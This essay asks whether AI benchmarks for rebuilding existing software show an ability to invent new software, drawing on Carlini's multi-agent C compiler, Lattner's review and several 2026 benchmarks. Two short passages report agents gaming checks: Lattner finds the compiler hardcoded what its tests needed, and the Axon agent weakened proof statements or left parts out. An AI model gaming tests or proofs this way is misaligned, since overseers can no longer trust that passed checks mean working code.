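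Boden concedes that the line between exploring and transforming is not sharp, because even a trivial change to the rules allows something that was impossible before. She also says that most H-creative work by professional scientists and artists is exploratory, including most of what Crick and Watson did. Requiring an AI to transform its field before calling its software new therefore sets a standard that most good programmers never meet.

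### Four levels at which software can be new

A program's *purpose* is what it helps people do. Early spreadsheets gave personal computers a new purpose by letting office workers change one figure in a budget and see every total update. A program's *behaviour* is the output it gives for each input, which is the function *f* in the formal definition of a specification.

Its *architecture* is how it is divided into main parts and how those parts pass information to each other. A company that wants to compile five programming languages for four kinds of processor could write 20 separate compilers. It could instead write five front ends, each translating one language into a shared intermediate form, and four back ends, each turning that form into instructions for one kind of processor. Someone writing a C program need not notice whether the company built nine parts or 20 compilers. The first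 engineers to use a shared form had a new idea about architecture, although the languages and processors stayed the same.

An *algorithm* is a series of steps for carrying out a calculation. Tony Hoare's quicksort, published in 1961, produces the same sorted list as older methods but is usually faster.

An agent rebuilding existing software can invent only the architecture and the algorithms, and it earns no credit for either on a test that compares only outputs. If a programmer in 1960 had invented quicksort while copying a sorting program, the copy would have printed the same lists as one that used a slower method. It would also have earned the same score, unless the evaluator timed the programs.

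### How 16 agents wrote a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes the project that Lattner reviewed. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for C, the language of much of the world's system software, including the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of Rust. It took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000.

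A short script started a new session whenever an agent finished one. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in its own container. It claimed a job by adding a text file to a shared folder, so that no other agent would start the same job. When it finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's. No agent was in charge. Most took whichever problem looked most obvious, but Carlini gave some standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or making the compiled programs run faster.

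Carlini set the goal of writing a C compiler from scratch that was compatible with GCC (a long-established free compiler), could compile the Linux kernel and could support several kinds of processor. Carlini also specified part of the design, requiring the compiler to use an intermediate form called SSA, in which each variable receives a value only once, because this makes it easier to improve a program in a series of separate steps. The agents had to work out how to build the compiler.

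The agents had no internet access, and Carlini calls the compiler a clean-room implementation, although the model had very probably seen the source code of several C compilers in training.

The model probably did not recite one of them. The agents produced 140 million tokens of output, or about 1,400 per line of the finished compiler. A line of code seldom takes more than a few dozen tokens, so most of the output must have been reasoning, notes, tests and code that the agents later replaced.

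### Existing tests and a trusted compiler

Carlini put most of the human effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, reasoning that agents given a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. Compilers suit this approach because engineers had already written large collections of tests for them, including GCC's "torture" tests. Carlini collected such suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs with the new compiler, and designed more tests after watching the agents make mistakes. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks that prevented agents from merging such changes.

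Separate tests also made it easy to divide the work, since each agent could take a different failure. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. Compiling the Linux kernel was harder to divide, because all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the script recompiled some of the selected files with GCC and tried again, until it had narrowed down which files caused the failure. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the agents had to search for those pairs afterwards.

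An agent in ProgramBench compares its copy's output with the original's. For Claude's C compiler, GCC made faults easier to find than such a comparison does, because it supplied working versions of every part except the suspected one. Someone inventing a new kind of program has no working parts to swap in.

The compiler task left more room than ProgramBench to differ from the original in one respect, because a compiler's output is itself a program, and many different sequences of machine instructions carry out the same C code correctly. For each input *x*, the set of acceptable outputs *S*(*x*) therefore contains far more than the instructions GCC would produce. Some of the others might run faster, so a compiler could match GCC in every test and still improve on it.

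### What the compiler could and could not do

The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 kernel for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It could also compile FFmpeg, the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Compiling FFmpeg is different from rebuilding it, because FFmpeg's developers had already written the code.

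Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same task. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program.

The Opus 4.6 compiler had several limits, which Carlini lists openly:

- On x86 processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60, so it called GCC for this step. It needed no such help on ARM or RISC-V.
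- Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished executable, still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video.
- It failed on some projects, so it could not simply replace an ordinary compiler.
- With all its optimisations switched on, the programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but did not fully succeed, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

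### Lattner's review

Lattner created LLVM, a set of compiler parts that many languages share, and Clang, the C compiler built on it. Anthropic had published the full history of Claude's compiler as well as the finished code, so Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, could also examine how the agents built it. The first major change set out the basic architecture all at once and followed the classic pattern. Lattner calls the result "a competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He means this as praise, because earlier AI tools could write single functions but could not keep a design consistent across a whole system.

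The compiler's design looked very familiar. It used LLVM terms such as `GetElementPtr`, an instruction that finds the address of an item inside a larger piece of data, and `Mem2Reg`, a step that moves variables out of memory so that later steps can handle them more easily. Lattner concludes that Claude in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust.

Some of this resemblance arose because Carlini asked for an SSA form, several optimisation steps and support for different processors, which are all central features of LLVM. But Carlini reports no instruction about names such as `GetElementPtr`, so those names are better evidence that the model drew on what it knew of LLVM.

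Lattner found flaws suggesting that the agents had worked towards passing the tests instead of building general solutions. The optimiser read finished assembly code back in as text instead of working on the intermediate form, where the program's structure is explicit. The parser, which reads C code, handled mistakes in that code poorly. Lattner worried most about how the compiler handled system headers, the files that tell a C program which functions the operating system provides. These are harder to read than ordinary code, and the compiler appeared not to read them at all. Instead, it had the items its tests needed written into it. Lattner expected it to do badly on programs unlike those tests.

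Lattner's review mainly concludes, "I see nothing novel in this implementation." Lattner attributes this to language models being "distribution followers", which produce work typical of what people have already written. Lattner argues that compilers progressed through new intermediate forms and new ways of structuring programs, and that an AI that is good at passing tests can't easily produce those because "There is no test suite for an idea that does not exist."

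### Is it a fault to learn from earlier compilers?

Some critics went further than Lattner. InfoQ (2026) quotes one who objected that the agents had trained "on the same code they were asked to reproduce" and another who asked why anyone would pay $20,000 for code already in the training data.

Lattner calls it ridiculous to criticize the compiler for learning from earlier work, and points out, "I certainly learned from GCC when building Clang!" Human engineers also study existing compilers, so if knowledge of GCC ruled out originality, hardly any modern compiler would count as original.

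Clang's developers learned from GCC and then decided that a compiler should do some things differently. They wanted clearer error messages than GCC gave, and parts that other programming tools could reuse. Claude's agents had instructions to be compatible with GCC and no reason to make such a decision. The comparison is a defense of how the agents learned, but it doesn't show that their compiler is as original as Clang.

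The defence also applies better to reused ideas than to reproduced text. Lattner mentions reports that the compiler reproduced standard headers and utility code closely resembling existing versions. A student of LLVM might rewrite its ideas in Rust, but reproducing a particular file is closer to copying.

### Did the compiler work beyond its tests?

Lattner's doubt about how well the compiler would generalise was easy to check. John Regehr (2026) leads a research group that built Csmith and YARPGen, which find compiler bugs by generating random C programs. Early results from other testers looked bad, with the compiler producing wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and five of 101 YARPGen programs.

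Regehr ran YARPGen until it found an error, reduced the failing program to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's Codex agent to fix the compiler. Most of the errors were basic mistakes in handling integers. C's unsigned integers can't be negative, so a 32-bit unsigned −8 should wrap around to 4,294,967,288, but the compiler sometimes treated it as an ordinary −8.

After 11 fixes, the compiler showed no further errors on about 200,000 new programs from YARPGen and about 200,000 from Csmith. If it had still failed on one such program in 50,000, it would have had only about a 2% chance of handling either set without an error. Regehr concludes that the compiler had not been "irrevocably specialized" for its original tests, though it easily might have been.

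This makes Lattner's prediction look too pessimistic for ordinary calculations. Several of the bugs were in optimisation steps that worked on the intermediate form, so Lattner's description of the optimiser can't apply to all of it. But both tools generate programs that use only part of the C language, and Regehr expects more bugs outside that part. Testing with random arithmetic probably also reveals little about how the compiler handles system headers.

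Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) tried rare features of C and found that the compiler handled many of them, including complex numbers and obscure rules about where a name is valid. However, the compiler also accepted many invalid programs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues linked this weakness to the compiler's test suite, while Shape of Code attributes it to the training data, since published source code nearly always compiles. Both explanations could be true, and either could lead an agent to neglect errors it seldom encountered.

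None of this makes the compiler more original. Regehr considers it impressive and beyond what many programmers could write in six months, but not even a useful prototype for people who work on production compilers. Regehr also notes that language models have seen many C compilers and are very good at translating ideas from one programming language to another.

### How much "nothing novel" proves

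| Level | Who or what settled it | Was it new in history? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Carlini | No |
| Behaviour | The C language and GCC | No |
| Architecture | Carlini in outline, the agents in detail | Lattner saw nothing novel |
| Algorithms | The agents | Lattner saw nothing novel |

Few people are better placed than Lattner to recognise a new idea in a compiler, so his verdict on this one is good evidence. But it is weak evidence about what the model could invent, because nobody had asked it to invent anything. An expert with the same instructions would probably also have chosen a proven design, since an untested one would have made it harder to compile Linux in two weeks.

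Finding nothing new in the compiler is weak evidence that the model can't invent new techniques, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can invent new compiler techniques. If it can't, its compiler will contain none. If it can but has no reason to, suppose it would still write a conventional compiler 95% of the time. Finding nothing new then lowers the 50% only to about 49%. If the task had required a new technique, and a model capable of inventing one would have managed it half the time, finding nothing new would lower the 50% to 33%.

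Lattner's remark about test suites is strongest for new purposes and new ways of structuring programs, whose value may become clear only after people have used them for years. It is weaker for algorithms, because people can write a speed test for sorting programs before a faster method exists, then use it to measure the improvement when someone finds one.

Carlini's project had a measure of this kind in the speed of the compiled programs, and one agent's job was to improve it. The programs still ran slower than those GCC produces with optimisations turned off. The compiler also never got the 16-bit code under 32 kilobytes, which GCC can do. These failures are more informative about Opus 4.6 than the compiler's conventional design is, because the agents had clear targets and missed them. But known techniques would have been enough to reach both targets, so the failures are better evidence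 of limits in engineering skill than of limits in invention.

*CreativeBench* (2026) attempts to test Lattner's idea that models stay near the centre of existing work by rewarding solutions that move away from it. Its programming problems are based on two of Boden's categories, combination and exploration. The combination problems ask models to bring together ideas from different areas, while the exploration problems add constraints that rule out some solutions. Larger models were much better at combining but only slightly better at exploring, and their solutions were more often correct but less divergent. These results give Lattner's idea some support, although they cover set problems and models from early 2026 or before.

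The result for combination is almost the reverse of what Boden expected in 2009. Boden thought combining would be the hardest kind of creativity for computers, because picking out worthwhile combinations takes vast general knowledge. Language models have since acquired much of that knowledge. Boden did think computers could invent things, and cites an AI program from the early 1980s whose design for a three-dimensional chip won a patent. A patented invention must not be obvious to a skilled person in the field, which would also be a reasonable standard for new algorithms in AI-built software.

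### Later projects on the same scale

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists Carlini's compiler alongside other large demonstrations, including a web browser that hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents built in a week for the software company Cursor. More recent projects have needed simpler setups. In *Ginux*, Gregory Kurtzer reports that a single long-running agent task produced a new operating system kernel in 11 days in the autumn of 2026. The kernel can run unmodified Linux programs and start Rocky Linux 10, a complete Linux system.

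According to TechSpot's *CentOS co-founder creates a Linux-compatible kernel in just 11 days* (2026), the agent used GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote about 139,000 lines of code and tests. Linux has 375 system calls, which programs use to get services from the kernel. Ginux fully supports 82 of them and partly supports 245. It runs only in a simulated computer. Running real software exposed bugs that the project's own tests had missed, as it did with Claude's compiler.

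Kurtzer describes Ginux as a "rapid integration of established systems mechanisms", which is close to Lattner's description of the compiler. Ginux has an unusual feature, isolated "domains" that the project presents as a stronger barrier between programs than ordinary containers. But Kurtzer set the architecture, the milestones and the conditions for passing each one, so the agent may deserve little credit for the idea.

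Axon, a compiler for a new language, is less of a copy. Martin Rinard (2026), in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, describes supervising Claude Code while it wrote the whole system in 34 days with Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The agent wrote the language definition, the compiler and a computer-checked proof that the compiler's central part translates every valid program correctly. No earlier compiler existed for this language, so the proof provided much of the checking that Carlini got from comparison with GCC. Each optimisation step must produce a certificate, in place of its own proof, showing that it preserved the program's meaning. A proven checker discards any change whose certificate fails.

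Axon's behaviour is new because nobody had defined this exact language before, but the methods were already established. Rinard points out that compiler verification is well understood and that earlier verified compilers are almost certainly in the training data. In Boden's terms, the agent was exploring a space that researchers had already mapped in some detail.

Axon also resembled Claude's compiler under random testing. The agents had developed it with a small set of benchmark programs. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) reports that most random inputs exposed a defect or led to a rejected certificate. After an agent made a small number of repairs, fresh random inputs produced no such problems. Rinard concludes that the agents had left isolated mistakes but had not built Axon just to pass its benchmarks.

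The agent needed the most help when its first approach to a proof failed. It would keep trying to prove a difficult or even false statement, or it would weaken the statement, add assumptions or leave out part of the proof. The solution was often to change another part of the compiler so that the statement became easy to prove. To help, Rinard would ask the agent why it was having trouble, look for gaps in its explanation, and suggest that a different strategy might work.

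## The argument that skill at rebuilding does not show skill at inventing

Lattner draws a general lesson from Claude's C Compiler: "Implementing known abstractions is not the same as inventing new ones." Anyone who reads a rebuilding score as a measure of inventiveness has to explain why this difference doesn't matter. The argument against reading the scores that way has four premises:

1. A rebuilding task supplies a complete, checkable account of the behaviour the evaluator wants.
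2. New software begins without such an account.
3. Supplying one takes skills that a rebuilding task does not exercise, such as choosing a problem, judging whether a solution is worth having, and revising the aim if it proves to be the wrong one.
4. A score supports claims only about tasks that use the same skills as the test.

If all four premises are true, rebuilding scores alone do not show that an AI can invent software. Premises 1 and 4 are too strong as stated, but weaker versions are enough for the conclusion.

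### Finding an answer and choosing one

Premise 1 seems to misdescribe ProgramBench. As Yang and colleagues emphasise, the agent has to discover the program's behaviour for itself. It has to guess how the program works, run it on an input that could prove the guess wrong, and guess again. Scientists study nature in much the same way, and being able to run experiments does not give them a complete account of physics.

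The comparison with science also shows that premise 1 should claim that people rebuilding software can settle disagreements by running the original program, which people designing new software don't have. Physicists who disagree about how a metal behaves can do an experiment. Similarly, if two agents disagree about what the original program prints when it reads an empty file, they can run it, and at least one of them will be wrong. Two people designing a new planner may disagree about whether it should remind users of unpaid bills. They could try both versions on users, but they would first have to agree on whether a good result means more bills paid, fewer complaints, more people still using the planner after a month, or something else.

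So premise 1 should say that a rebuilding task makes a complete account available, since the agent may have to work to get it. The rest of the argument needs only this weaker claim, because the right answers still exist before the agent starts. But the change concedes that doing well on ProgramBench shows an agent can investigate an unfamiliar system. People who write new software need that skill too, for example when their program has to work with a payment service whose manual is incomplete.

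### New programs with familiar parts

Few new programs are new in every part. A planner that shares appointments within a family has to store data, check passwords, send email and read calendar files from other programs. Published standards and well-known libraries cover all of these. One might object to premise 2 on the grounds that if an agent can build each part from a precise description, there isn't much left to invent.

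Success with the parts is a poor guide to success with the whole, however. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give the example of an agent that has an 80% chance of making each of four independent repairs. Its chance of making all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If it actually succeeds only 10% of the time, the ordinary accumulation of errors can't explain the whole shortfall. Its earlier edits may have damaged the code, or it may have lost track of the goal. Peng and colleagues measure the unexplained part as

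Γ = ln(expected success ÷ observed success),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Γ is about 1.41 in this example, and would be zero if the agent did as well on the whole task as its results on the parts predict.

They also cite results from SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 stages of development in seven codebases. Agents scored about 80% or higher when they began each stage from a clean copy of the code. When they had to continue from their own earlier work, the best score was 38%. On scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one combination of model and harness fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Some of this drop may be ordinary accumulation of errors, but nobody had yet used the single-stage scores to predict how large that effect would be over the whole sequence. In both conditions, somebody else had laid out the stages, which an agent inventing a program would have to do itself.

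An agent could also write the missing specification itself and then build from it, as many programmers do. This would turn an unspecified program into an unbuilt one, and rebuilding scores would then seem more relevant. But the agent's chance of producing something useful would still depend on the specification:

P(useful program) = P(good specification) × P(program meets it, given a good specification).

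Ignoring lucky cases in which a bad specification leads to a useful program, an agent's chance of inventing a useful program is the chance that it writes a good specification multiplied by the chance that it can then build the program. Rebuilding scores are evidence only about the second chance. If an agent has a 5% chance of writing a good specification and a 90% chance of building from it, it succeeds 4.5% of the time. Perfect building skill would raise that only to 5%.

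The formula understates the chance of success for an agent that can try again. Suppose the agent releases a planner, finds that nobody uses it, and writes a different specification. If it writes ten independent specifications, each with a 5% chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To benefit, the agent has to recognise the good one. A rebuilding task doesn't require this, because the original program defines success from the start.

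### Skills that a fixed target leaves out

Rebuilding and inventing involve much of the same work, so premise 3 may look exaggerated. Epoch AI points out that an agent without the source code can't translate a program piece by piece, so it has to devise a structure for the whole. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, thinks the more complex programs in MirrorCode require "architectural taste" to keep the code from falling apart. Agents on long tasks also have to plan, find their own bugs and recover from bad decisions. All of these skills would help them write a new program.

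Premise 3 can be true even though rebuilding and inventing software share all these skills. The premise is only that inventing software takes some further skills, and lacking one of them can be enough to fail. A good translator has many of a novelist's skills, such as writing convincing dialogue, but translating a hundred novels would not show that the translator could invent a plot.

Language models in early 2026 were much better at rebuilding programs than at picking good ones to rebuild, which is a small example of the difference between rebuilding and inventing. Tom Adamczewski, a senior research engineer at Epoch AI who helped create MirrorCode, found that models did not have great taste in choosing programs for the benchmark. Burnham had a similar experience when asking models for unsolved mathematics problems that would suit a benchmark. These are two people's impressions, and Adamczewski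 noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were already making better suggestions.

When the target is fixed, good judgement can even count against an agent. For example, a calendar that is more accurate for Italian users counts as a worse copy of `cal`. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the company Surge AI that is designed to reward such judgement. Senior software engineers wrote its 60 tasks, which are mostly about private codebases that companies use in their products. The requests are deliberately vague, such as "Make this faster". Ten tasks rest on a false premise that the agent should challenge, and for some tasks the right response contains no code.

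Each task has a hidden list of criteria. A language model reads the record of the agent's work, runs the agent's code, and then grades the attempt. The attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two most serious categories. Of those criteria, 54% concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent warned of a risk that the request didn't mention, or whether it reported truthfully what it had checked. Heiner and colleagues also considered three other models as graders. In a separate study, each of the three agreed with a software engineer on 85% to 86% of the criteria, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other.

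In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46.1%. Thirteen of the 19 models passed less than 19%. Fable 5.2 scored 20 percentage points higher than the previous version, Fable 5.1, which passed 32.2%. Evaluators can evidently measure at least some of the judgement that rebuilding tasks leave out, and models are getting better at exercising that judgement.

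However, *sudo L7* covers only part of what premise 3 describes. In each task, somebody has already chosen the product and made a request, and an expert has already decided what a good response contains. The benchmark tests how an agent handles an incomplete request, not whether it can spot a need that nobody has mentioned. The engineers also built every task around a place where a leading model had failed, so the low scores partly result from this choice.

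### What a benchmark is supposed to measure

Premise 4 concerns *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers presented any evidence of construct validity.

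Bean and colleagues give GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as one example. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics but a less valid measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and much logical reasoning has nothing to do with school mathematics.

The ProgramBench paper takes a similar step. It opens by describing people who use language models to turn ideas into complete software projects, then presents the benchmark as a measure of how well agents develop software "from scratch". But the agent's task is to match a program that somebody has already developed, so the word "rebuild" in the paper's title describes the test more accurately.

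*Content validity*, one part of construct validity, is the extent to which a test's tasks cover the important aspects of an ability. ProgramBench's 200 varied projects cover the rebuilding of command-line programs fairly well, but they cover invention badly because no task includes deciding what to build.

A test has *predictive validity* if its scores predict performance elsewhere, and it can do this without resembling what it predicts. For example, doctors can learn something about an older person's general health from their grip strength, because studies have linked the two. Premise 4 is therefore too strict. It should be that a score supports claims about tasks requiring other skills only if there is evidence of a link. A defender of rebuilding tests could accept this and reply that AI benchmarks already provide such evidence, because scores on very different tests tend to rise together.

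### How closely benchmark scores agree

AI models' rankings on different benchmarks agree strongly. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

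More recent studies found similar results. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared scores from July 2026 on 12 benchmarks, including tests of scientific knowledge, following instructions and professional work. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in their scores. If one general ability explains these results, a model that is very good at rebuilding software should also be better than most models at inventing new software.

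That may be true, but being better than most is not the same as being good. Here are some invented scores for five models:

| Model | Rebuilding test | Invention test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% |
| B | 80% | 4% |
| C | 70% | 3% |
| D | 60% | 2% |
| E | 50% | 1% |

With no ties, the formula for rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Every *d* in the table is zero, so ρ is 1. The ordinary correlation is also 1, because each extra ten points on the rebuilding test comes with exactly one extra point on the invention test.

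Someone who knew only the rebuilding scores and the correlation could predict that model A would come first on the invention test, but not whether it would score 5% or 85%. Converting one score into the other would require giving the invention test to at least a few of the models, and those results would be the real evidence about invention.

Real scores can differ nearly as much. GPT-6 Astra solved 88% of the tasks in Zero2Repo but passed only 31.1% of its attempts at *sudo L7*. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82% and passed 46.1%. The ranking of the two models also reverses, although GPT-6 Astra's lead in Zero2Repo is only one task and could easily be chance. A person choosing between two models may care mostly about their ranking, but a company deciding whether to let an agent design its next product needs to know how well the agent performs in absolute terms.

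### Why the scores rise together

Some of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged five to 15, taller children tend to read better because they are usually older. Among ten-year-olds alone, height would predict little about reading ability. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about AI models, since models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

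Zhu measured this effect and found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the variation the benchmarks had in common from 74.5% to about 60%. Time therefore explains only part of the agreement, and Zhu also points out that newer models really are more capable. But a single factor missed some information, since statistical models with several factors were slightly better at predicting each benchmark from the others, at least with the simple linear methods that worked best overall.

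Two tests can rank the same models differently even when both involve code. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) examined ten base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to work as agents. It measured how well simple coding tests predicted the models' performance as agents after that training. One test had a rank correlation of 0.83 with later performance, while HumanEval had a correlation of −0.39. The negative figure probably doesn't mean that skill at HumanEval makes a worse agent, because there were only ten models and scores on some of the tests were bunched closely together.

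Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the general agreement among benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does at everything, so a developer who improves it improves every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them at the same time. The scores would be much the same in both worlds.

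The article finds slight evidence for the contingent world. After removing the general factor, it found a weaker pattern in which models did well at agent tasks but less well at vision and advanced mathematics. Versions of Claude fitted this pattern best, and Anthropic had concentrated on making them good at coding as agents. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites a consistent result from Shibaev and colleagues, who found that optimising for one coding benchmark had limited benefits on other tests.

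In a deep world, progress at rebuilding would bring progress at inventing, but in a contingent world it would do so only if developers also trained models to invent, which is harder to arrange. Yang and colleagues note that the process they used to create ProgramBench can also generate training data. Any open-source project that produces a program can become an exercise with an automatic score. No similar process can produce thousands of exercises in deciding what to build, because there is no existing program to check the answers against. Rebuilding skill could therefore improve much faster than inventive skill, even if the two have risen together so far.

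### Burnham and Adamczewski on how far results extend

Burnham and Adamczewski discussed the wider problem on Epoch AI's podcast in 2026, before the release of MirrorCode. The host asked why models that could answer the graduate-level science questions in the GPQA Diamond benchmark could not do all the work of a scientist.

Burnham answered that MirrorCode had never been presented as a test of skill at inventing. A good score shows that a model can do tasks like those in the test, and people who claim only this will "never go wrong" unless the model has trained on the answers. Burnham advises evaluators to choose tasks that matter in themselves, so that nobody has to generalise far from the results. Burnham thinks MirrorCode meets this standard because people who have a precise specification can use its results to judge how complex a program they can expect AI to build from that specification.

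Adamczewski agreed with the rule but doubted that it was clear enough to apply, because it leaves open which tasks count as similar. People nearly always want to generalise beyond the test itself, and it is hard to say where they should stop. Adamczewski gave the example of GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, which its creators had hoped would give early warning of automation. Models did well on it without a matching change in productivity statistics. Adamczewski also admitted to having been wrong about GPQA, and in 2020 would have expected a model that could answer half of its questions to affect the economy far more than such models later did.

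Burnham replied that nobody should have expected high GDPval scores to mean automation, because the tasks, unlike most jobs, come with a clear assignment and all the necessary documents. Burnham also thought Adamczewski was underrating how informative benchmarks had been, since the rising scores had come before enormous investment in AI and growing revenue. Coding agents had also proved useful for work that did not closely resemble the benchmark tasks, though Burnham acknowledged that AI companies might have achieved this by training the models on many more kinds of task than outsiders could see.

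Adamczewski's examples are stronger evidence about economic effects than about ability. A model might be able to do a job without changing productivity statistics, because companies are slow to reorganise or the law requires a human signature. The failed predictions therefore don't show that the models lacked the skills the benchmarks measured, though they do show that a well-informed person who builds benchmarks for a living can read too much into one.

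The question about similar tasks is harder to answer. Rebuilding SQLite resembles inventing a new kind of database in its subject, its length and the amount of debugging involved, but it has more in common with rebuilding a calendar program in how the agent learns what to do. Premise 3 suggests comparing tasks by the skills they require, which would put inventing a database outside the range of Burnham's rule. But that comparison uses a human list of skills, and a model may divide up the work differently, so only testing models on inventing software can settle the question. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* points out that outsiders can't even be sure which tasks are unusual for a model, because they don't know what it saw in training.

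### What MirrorCode's authors expect

MirrorCode makes a limited claim. On the benchmark's website, Epoch AI says it expects that the abilities MirrorCode measures "would generalize to an unseen codebase".

Testing a model on an unseen program instead of a public one changes only whether the model might remember the code. Epoch AI's evidence is about how much memory contributed to the scores, so it can't show how well an agent would manage with no original to copy.

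On the podcast, Adamczewski described a similarly narrow aim for the benchmark. He said MirrorCode should help show whether AI can do anything in software engineering "if we tell an AI system very precisely what to do". Readers who take a high score as proof that AI can replace a company's product designers are claiming more than he did.

### Why it does not follow that AI cannot invent

The four premises support the conclusion that rebuilding scores alone do not show an ability to invent software, but not the much stronger claim that AI lacks the ability. Similarly, an eye test does not measure hearing, so a doctor who gave only that test could not conclude that the patient was deaf.

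METR drew the same distinction in its study of patches that passed their tests but that maintainers would reject. It said it was not claiming that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches, and it thought better instructions could probably fix many of the problems. METR also had the maintainers review human patches that their projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. Without that comparison, the agents would have looked worse than they were. METR advised treating benchmarks as one piece of evidence about usefulness.

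Lattner sometimes goes further than the modest conclusion, and ends the review of Claude's compiler by saying that meaning, direction and responsibility in software "remain fundamentally human". This may well be right as a view about who should be accountable for software. Supporting it as a prediction about what AI can do would require evidence that models fail when asked to invent something, under conditions in which a capable inventor could succeed. Neither the compiler nor any rebuilding test provides that evidence.

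A low score at rebuilding also does not show that a model is useless for making new software. When every model scored zero in the first ProgramBench experiments, many people were already using language models to turn their own ideas into software. They did not need their programs to match an existing one on hundreds of tests, and they could change their plans when an agent produced something different from what they had imagined.

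## What copies of existing software are worth

Burnham advises choosing test tasks that matter in themselves, and defenders of rebuilding benchmarks can use this advice as another reply to their critics. A biologist who needs gotree's commands does not care whether the program contains a new idea. Someone who keeps a 20-year-old computer to run one program would pay for a copy that does exactly the same thing on a new computer. If such copies are useful, it is worth knowing how well AI can make them, whatever the scores show about invention.

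### Rewriting a program for its owner

A company can copy its own software, for example by rewriting a C program in Rust, because C allows memory mistakes that attackers can exploit and Rust's compiler rejects most of them. It might also rewrite a Python program in a faster language. These copies don't take sales from anyone, so any benefit to the company beyond the cost of the work is a gain overall.

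Lattner expects AI to take over much of the work of rewriting programs and moving them between systems. His review of Claude's C Compiler describes this work as necessary but rarely innovative, and as something AI does unusually well. The compiler partly supports his view, since he saw much of it as a translation of older compilers.

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* extends the idea to banks, many of which still run programs in COBOL, a language from 1959. A bank can run the old and new programs on the same transactions and compare every result, so an agent can check its own work. Earlier in 2026, a single blog post about COBOL caused a sharp fall in the shares of IBM, whose mainframes run many of these programs. The fall reflected investors' expectations and isn't evidence that any bank has replaced its systems.

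A company's rewrite is easier than a ProgramBench task in that the agent can read the source code and question its maintainers. But a rewrite meant to save time has to run fast, which ProgramBench barely tests. A company planning one would learn more from a benchmark that measured how fast the copies run.

### Games rebuilt byte for byte

Hobbyists have used AI to recover the source code of many commercial video games, usually by *matching decompilation*. The publisher sold only machine instructions, so the hobbyist first has to work out which compiler produced them. Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, concludes that the programmers of Snowboard Kids 2, a racing game, probably used GCC 2.7.2. The hobbyist then writes C code for one function, compiles it with the same compiler and settings, and revises it until every byte of the result matches the original.

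This check is stricter than any used by a rebuilding benchmark. If the whole file matches, the new source code behaves the same as the original for every possible input, which no finite set of tests can guarantee. The task is also different, because the agent can read the machine instructions and translate them, which ProgramBench prevents.

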